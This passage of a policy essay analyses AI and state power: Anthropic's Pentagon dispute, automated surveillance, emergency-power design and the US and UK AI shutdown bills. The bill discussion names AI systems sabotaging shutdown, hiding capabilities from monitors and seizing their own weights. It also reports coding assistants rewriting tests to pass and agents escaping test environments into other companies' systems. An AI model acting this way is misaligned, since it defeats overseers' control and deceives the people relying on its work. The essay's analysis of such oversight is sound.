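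On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

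The refusal was a weak safeguard. Anthropic's limit existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have detected a violation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately, without the constraints Anthropic had sought. Lin acknowledged that even a complete victory in court would leave the government free to buy from another company.

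The refusal made the dispute public. It produced court records that show what the Pentagon asked for, and legislators learned from it that existing law might permit more than they intended. Such disclosure is useful, but it depends on a company being willing to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and the next chief executive may not be willing. People would also not always welcome a supplier's veto. A company could refuse to screen for pathogens after a legislature had voted for screening, much as Apple and Google blocked the NHS app's update.

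### What happens when software replaces the staff

Mass surveillance used to need many employees, and any of them could refuse an order or tell a journalist. Reading one message a day from each of 300 million people, at a minute per message, would take about 625,000 people working eight hours a day. If AI read every message and passed one in 10,000 to a person for a ten-minute check, 625 people could do the work.

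Suppose also that each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of exposing an abuse. With 625,000 employees, somebody would almost certainly expose it within a year. With 625, the chance that anyone would is about 6% a year, or 46% over ten years. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence each other, but a thousandfold cut in staff would weaken this check under almost any assumptions.

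Employees' willingness to object or leak was never a reliable check on surveillance agencies. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, and very few of them objected in public. The American telephone records programme ran under court orders for seven years before Edward Snowden leaked one. Leaks can also expose legitimate operations. But employees are often the only people who know that an agency is misleading its judges and inspectors, so losing them would also weaken formal oversight.

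Developers could restore some of this resistance by training models to refuse illegal surveillance. A government that wanted an obedient system could choose a different model, though, or remove the training from one whose weights it controlled. The version of Claude for national security users records a risk score for each request, but it cannot intervene based on the score, and Anthropic cannot see it.

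Automation could also make oversight more thorough. A computer system can log every request, the model that handled it and the result, whereas an official who reads a file may leave no record. Human auditors now often rely on samples. Spending 30 minutes on each of the FBI's roughly 3 million searches in 2021 would have taken about 800 auditors a full year. AI could check every search and pass the doubtful ones to human auditors.

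The uncounted FBI filter shows that such logs can be incomplete, because a system records only what its designers decide to count. AI could create a much larger gap of this kind. The American rules on Section 702 apply when somebody searches for a particular American. An official might instead ask a model to read the whole collection and list the ten most suspicious people. That could expose Americans' messages without anyone entering an American's name, and it is unclear whether the rules would treat it as a search for any of them. An inspector would need to see the instructions given to the model as well as the names that people typed. The agency should not be able to edit the logs, and the auditors should use a different model from the agency's, since two copies of the same model would tend to miss the same violations.

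### Asking the legislature first

One proposed response to AI replacing agency staff is legislative consent, which would require an agency to get the legislature's approval before it deploys a major AI system. Hiring thousands of analysts requires the legislature to approve a large budget, but an agency that can do the same work with software may never need that approval.

More than 20 American cities and counties have tried something similar with police technology. San Francisco's 2019 law required city departments to get approval from the elected Board of Supervisors before using new surveillance tools. The law forced the police to explain in public what each tool was for, but voters weakened it in March 2024 by letting the police try new tools for up to a year before seeking approval. In New Orleans, after the council restricted facial recognition, officers received live alerts for about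 two years from a private camera network that ran the software. A consent law for AI would therefore have to cover services that an agency buys or receives from others.

The hardest part of a law requiring legislative approval for major systems is defining "major". A threshold based on cost would miss cheap software that reads everyone's messages. One based on the number of people whose data the system processes would work better for surveillance, though it would also cover tax and health systems that raise fewer concerns. Models change every few months, so a vote on each update would be unworkable. Legislators could instead approve a purpose and a set of data, and require a new vote when either changes. A system approved to search for pathogen threats would then need a new vote before it could also search for drug deals, even if the software stayed the same.

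Legislators are better placed to refuse a surveillance system before it is deployed than when it comes up for renewal, because by then the agency has built its work around the system and can argue that losing it would leave a dangerous gap. Requiring their consent in advance would do little to restrain a majority that wanted the surveillance. Intelligence agencies would also ask for approval in secret, from committees that see mostly what the agencies show them.

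## Writing emergency powers that expire: the AI shutdown bills

A majority that wants an emergency power can approve it in advance and then keep renewing it while in office. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposes preventing this by making each renewal harder to pass than the last.

### Rising majorities

Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorism, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It has five steps:

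1. After a major attack, the president may declare an emergency alone, but only for a week or two, which gives the legislature time to meet.
2. A simple majority of legislators may extend it for two months.
3. A 60% majority may extend it for two more.
4. The next two months require 70%.
5. Every later extension also lasts two months and requires 80%.

Under Ackerman's proposal, just over a fifth of the legislature could end an emergency after a little over six months. The proposal would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and would compensate innocent people whom the government detained.

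This rule would have changed the history of Britain's "temporary" terrorism powers of 1974. In the years when Labour voted against renewing them, it always held about a third or more of the seats in the House of Commons. Its votes never came close to defeating the government, but they would have been enough to deny it a 70% majority.

South Africa's 1996 constitution contains a milder version. The government may declare a state of emergency only when something threatens the life of the nation and the declaration is necessary to restore peace and order. The declaration lasts 21 days. The National Assembly can extend it by a simple majority for up to three months, but every further extension needs a public debate and the votes of 60% of all members. Courts can rule on whether the declaration itself is valid. The drafters had recently seen the apartheid government renew a national state of emergency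 every year from 1986 to 1990.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 relies on short deadlines instead. Ministers can make emergency regulations without asking Parliament first, if an emergency has begun or is about to begin and existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers can make new ones, but both houses must approve those too. They cannot use the regulations to change the Human Rights Act or to create an offence that carries more than three months in prison.

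### How governments avoided the strict laws

When COVID-19 arrived, both countries governed mainly through other laws.

| Law | First time limit | How it continues | Main basis for COVID-19 restrictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African constitution, section 37 | 21 days | Votes in the National Assembly, at 60% after the first | No |
| South Africa's Disaster Management Act 2002 | Three months | A minister extends it a month at a time | Yes |
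| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Seven days after ministers present the regulations | Both houses approve; new regulations after 30 days | No |
| UK Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, urgent procedure | 28 days, not counting long recesses | Both houses approve once | Yes, in England |

South Africa's state of disaster began on 15 March 2020, and ministers kept extending it until early April 2022 under the Disaster Management Act, which let them do so without a vote in the National Assembly. A constitutional state of emergency of that length would have required eight Assembly votes, seven of them with at least 60% support. The governing African National Congress held 57.5% of the seats, so it would have needed opposition support every three months from July 2020.

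In England, ministers made the first lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020, the day after Parliament had left for its Easter break. The Commons did not vote on them until 4 May, 39 days later, because the recess did not count towards the 28-day limit for a vote. The Civil Contingencies Act would have required ministers to recall Parliament.

Both governments had some justification for using the laxer law. A state of disaster does not suspend constitutional rights, and South African judges could still strike down individual restrictions. The British Act is available only when existing law is inadequate, so ministers who had adequate powers under a public health law could not easily claim to need the stricter Act. A last-resort law therefore loses its purpose if a laxer law covers the same crisis.

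An AI emergency law could fail in the same way. If Congress strictly limited the president's power to order an AI system shut down, the president might turn to the Defense Production Act or economic sanctions instead. To prevent this, legislators would have to make the new law the only lawful route to a shutdown.

### Objections to the rising vote

David Cole, another American law professor, objects in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that voting does little to protect foreigners or an unpopular minority, because legislators will readily renew powers that fall on them, and Ackerman would let the government detain people briefly without individual evidence against them. Cole puts more trust in judges. Ackerman replies in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that judges tend to give way just after an attack, when people most need protection. He also argues that a president without a limited emergency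 law will call the crisis a war and claim powers with no end date.

Adrian Vermeule raises a more practical objection in *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2006), that legislators frightened enough to need the rising vote may also be frightened enough to get rid of it. In the United States, a later simple majority could repeal Ackerman's scheme because it would be an ordinary statute. Ackerman's best answer is to pass it in calm times, so that legislators would at least have to repeal it openly. The pandemic supports Vermeule's doubts, but it also shows that a government can avoid a strict law without repealing it if another law is available.

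Ackerman's scheme suits an order to shut down an AI system much better than it suits preventive surveillance or DNA screening, because a shutdown order responds to a particular event and ought to end. Ackerman would allow a declaration only after an attack, so his design does not support monitoring people to prevent a first one. An 80% requirement would also soon end measures that should be permanent, such as DNA screening.

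### The American bill

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026 (US Congress, 2026). The bill would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown (Lieu, 2026). It would apply to companies that sell access to AI systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The secretary would have to update these definitions every year, and so could widen or narrow the law without a vote in Congress.

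These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running and to cut off its users. The secretary could issue an order after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- The system, or somebody else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
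- The system hides a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights.

Only the second of these requires any harm. Not requiring harm is sensible for a system that resists being switched off, since waiting for deaths could be disastrous. But the last one is very broad. A coding assistant that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Assistants have done this often, so an official who wanted a pretext to act against a company could probably find one every week.

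The exception for structured testing creates the opposite problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other companies' systems, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reports. A company could argue that such an escape happened during a test and so was not a covered incident. The secretary could reply that the test ended when the agent got out. Congress could settle this by adding one sentence stating that a test ends when the agent leaves the test environment.

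The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must then preserve the model weights and telemetry (the technical records of how the system ran), tell users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials check compliance through audits, telemetry or on-site inspections.

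A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. Within 60 days of the order, the company can also challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. That court deferred to the Pentagon over Anthropic in September, so it is unlikely to question the secretary's view of the danger.

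The order reasonably stays in force during an objection, because an out-of-control system could do a great deal of damage in five days. The 15 days the company has to report a covered incident to the government are harder to justify. The British cybersecurity bill would require a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

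Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year from AI could cover that fine from its daily AI revenue, so the fine alone might not persuade the largest developers to comply. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more.

The secretary must report each order to Congress, but Lieu's bill sets no deadline for the report and does not give Congress a vote. Neither the orders nor the power itself has an end date, and the secretary has no duty to review whether the danger has passed. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

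### The British amendments

In Britain, legislators tried to add a shutdown power to a government cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed it as a new clause, NC12, with the backing of eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers make regulations allowing them to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it runs.

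A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
- An AI system caused this or contributed to it, whether or not it was acting autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

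This threshold is much higher than the American one, because an AI system that merely pursued the wrong goal would not meet it. It also covers criminals who use AI to attack a hospital network, but not somebody who uses a chatbot to design a virus, since no network would be compromised.

The Commons passed the bill without the clause on 16 June, and the bill moved to the House of Lords the next day, as UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) records. There, Baroness Kidron and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version of the clause, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). ITPro reports that Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. As drafted, however, the clause would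 let a minister act only after a system had compromised at least one important network.

Sobel's clause covers only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. The Lords version also covers a system "operating from data centres", so a minister could act against a model before its developer releases it.

Under both versions, the minister must report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each house. Neither house gets a vote, and the order does not lapse if the minister never reports. The order has no end date. Instead, regulations must set out an incident report and preventive measures that an operator has to complete before restarting. This puts the burden on the operator, whereas a sunset clause would require the government to justify continuing the shutdown.

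Neither version contains an express test of proportionality, although the same bill does elsewhere. The government's amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let ministers restrict the use of risky suppliers only if a direction is necessary and its requirements proportionate. If ministers extended that power to new organisations by urgent regulations, those regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both houses approved them, as the lockdown rules did, with the same allowance for recesses. A lapse would not undo anything ministers had already done. British courts would probably apply a proportionality test to a shutdown order anyway, because it interferes with property, but an operator would have to bring a case first.

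Sobel's clause gives operators a right to go to the High Court only when officials enforce the rules directly, for example by closing premises because they believe an operator has committed an offence or may be about to. An operator would have to challenge the original shutdown order through ordinary judicial review. When the High Court hears a case under the clause, it can change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

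The Lords version contains a drafting mistake that might weaken even this right. It adds a subsection on prison sentences, which moves the enforcement powers from subsection 6 to subsection 7, but the duty to tell operators about the High Court still refers to "powers under subsection (6)". Read literally, the safeguard applies to a subsection that contains no powers. A judge would probably correct such an obvious mistake, but nobody should have to argue about it during an emergency.

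### The bills side by side

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Commons clause, NC12 | Lords version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident has occurred; three of the four kinds require no harm | AI contributed to a network compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | The same, but also covers unreleased systems |
| Proportionality | Action must be proportionate to the incident | No express test | No express test |
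| End date | None | None; operators must complete set steps before restarting | None; operators must complete set steps before restarting |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | High Court, for enforcement action | High Court, with a faulty cross-reference |
| Legislature | Report with no deadline; no vote | Report within seven days and a debate; no vote | Report within seven days and a debate; no vote |
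| Compensation | None | The High Court may order it | The High Court may order it |
| Punishment | Up to $20 million a day | An offence with no stated penalty | Up to two years in prison |

A law that combined the British trigger and compensation with the American proportionality rule would be better than any of the three bills. It would still need an end date, which is harder to set for a shutdown order than for detention powers. When detention powers expire, the government has to release people, but if a shutdown order expired on a fixed day, a company could switch a dangerous system back on.

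One solution is to separate the emergency order from the decision to restart. The order could lapse within days unless a court confirmed it, and after a few weeks unless the legislature did. By then, a regulator could have used ordinary law to set conditions for running the system safely, with a normal right of appeal. A government with good evidence of danger would have time to act on it, but could not keep the order in force without evidence. This would work only if the ordinary law existed before the emergency.

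An open-ended order also gives officials leverage over a company. A firm that earns $500 million a year from a system loses about $1.4 million each day it is off, or more than $80 million in 60 days. Officials could offer to lift the order if the company agreed to something unrelated to safety, such as dropping a contract term that limits surveillance.

Britain may not need a new power to close a data centre. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption to energy or communications, and lets ministers prohibit activities. They could probably use it against an AI system that was disabling hospitals or power supplies. The Act has the deadlines that the last-resort clauses lack, so passing either clause would give ministers a laxer alternative, much as the public health law did in 2020. The clauses would, however, usefully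 require operators to install the means of shutting down, keep secure lines to the government and practise using them. Parliament could adopt those duties and leave the shutdown order under the 2004 Act.

### Would a British switch work?

The British government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about superintelligent systems built in the United States.

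This is a strong objection to cutting off British users of a model that runs abroad. It is weaker against closing a British data centre running the dangerous system, since nobody else can do that as quickly. The American bill would reach more of the companies that matter, but not copies of a model that had already left their control.

A month later, the AI minister told Parliament that officials were planning how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). They were also considering how the bill could help organisations guard against loss of control, for instance by having them report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government proposed an amendment intended to help it understand how AI security incidents happen. In *Britain is quietly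 seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critic objects that a clause tabled that month would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

The bill had not become law by 5 December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter.

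### Switching off machines and watching people

Officials can order a company to turn off a computer without reading anyone's messages or learning who uses the system. The order interferes mainly with the company's property and its customers' work. Millions of users would notice within minutes if a popular chatbot stopped working, so a shutdown power is less likely than secret monitoring to continue unnoticed.

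A shutdown can still threaten rights. People use chatbots to find information and to write, so a shutdown during an election could work as censorship. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after Turkey blocked all of Google Sites to stop access to one website. A government that closed a whole data centre because of one AI system would face the same complaint from every other customer. The American bill deals with this better than the British clauses because it lets the secretary order something milder than a shutdown.

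That flexibility also brings the American bill closer to surveillance. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that they or the secretary identified as risky. A violation of the company's terms of service would be enough, even if no AI system was out of control. Companies can find patterns of use only by monitoring users, so a duty to act on those patterns encourages more monitoring. Under the bill, only the company could challenge an order, so a suspended user would have no right of appeal.

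Telemetry raises a similar problem. The bill does not define the term, so it could include users' conversations as well as measurements of the system's behavior. After an order, a company would have to preserve this data, with no date for deleting it, and officials could examine it during an audit or inspection. The bill would not stop them from using what they found to investigate a user for an unrelated crime. Police in Singapore gained access to contact-tracing data through this kind of gap. Congress could close the gap by limiting telemetry to what investigators need to understand the incident, barring other uses and setting a deletion date.

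The British clauses contain much less about users. They cover buildings, equipment and emergency drills, and give no power to suspend individual accounts. But they also permit "any other action necessary to control the risk", which could extend to users' data, so Parliament would need to rule that out expressly.

### Planning before the emergency

A minister cannot sensibly order a shutdown without knowing what a system is doing and where it runs. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the government prepare for AI emergencies by taking powers to make companies share information and to restrict access to their models in a crisis. Restricting access is a useful step short of a shutdown, because a company could withdraw one dangerous ability while hospitals keep using the system. The power to demand information is more likely to expand, since officials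 can always say they need to know more. It would be easier to limit if it covered models and incidents but not the content of users' conversations.

China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, includes AI safety among the risks that officials must prepare for. A government-backed safety framework published that September discusses loss of human control and recommends mechanisms that can halt a system in extreme circumstances. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not ratified it, so it has no duty to notify other states if it suspends rights in an AI emergency.

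On paper, Chinese law sets limits on emergency measures that the British clauses do not. It requires officials to match their response to the danger, choose the option that best protects people's rights and stop once the threat is under control. But no independent court or opposition party can hold them to these limits. During the pandemic, officials confined people to their homes under these rules until December 2022, when the government abandoned its zero-COVID policy after street protests.
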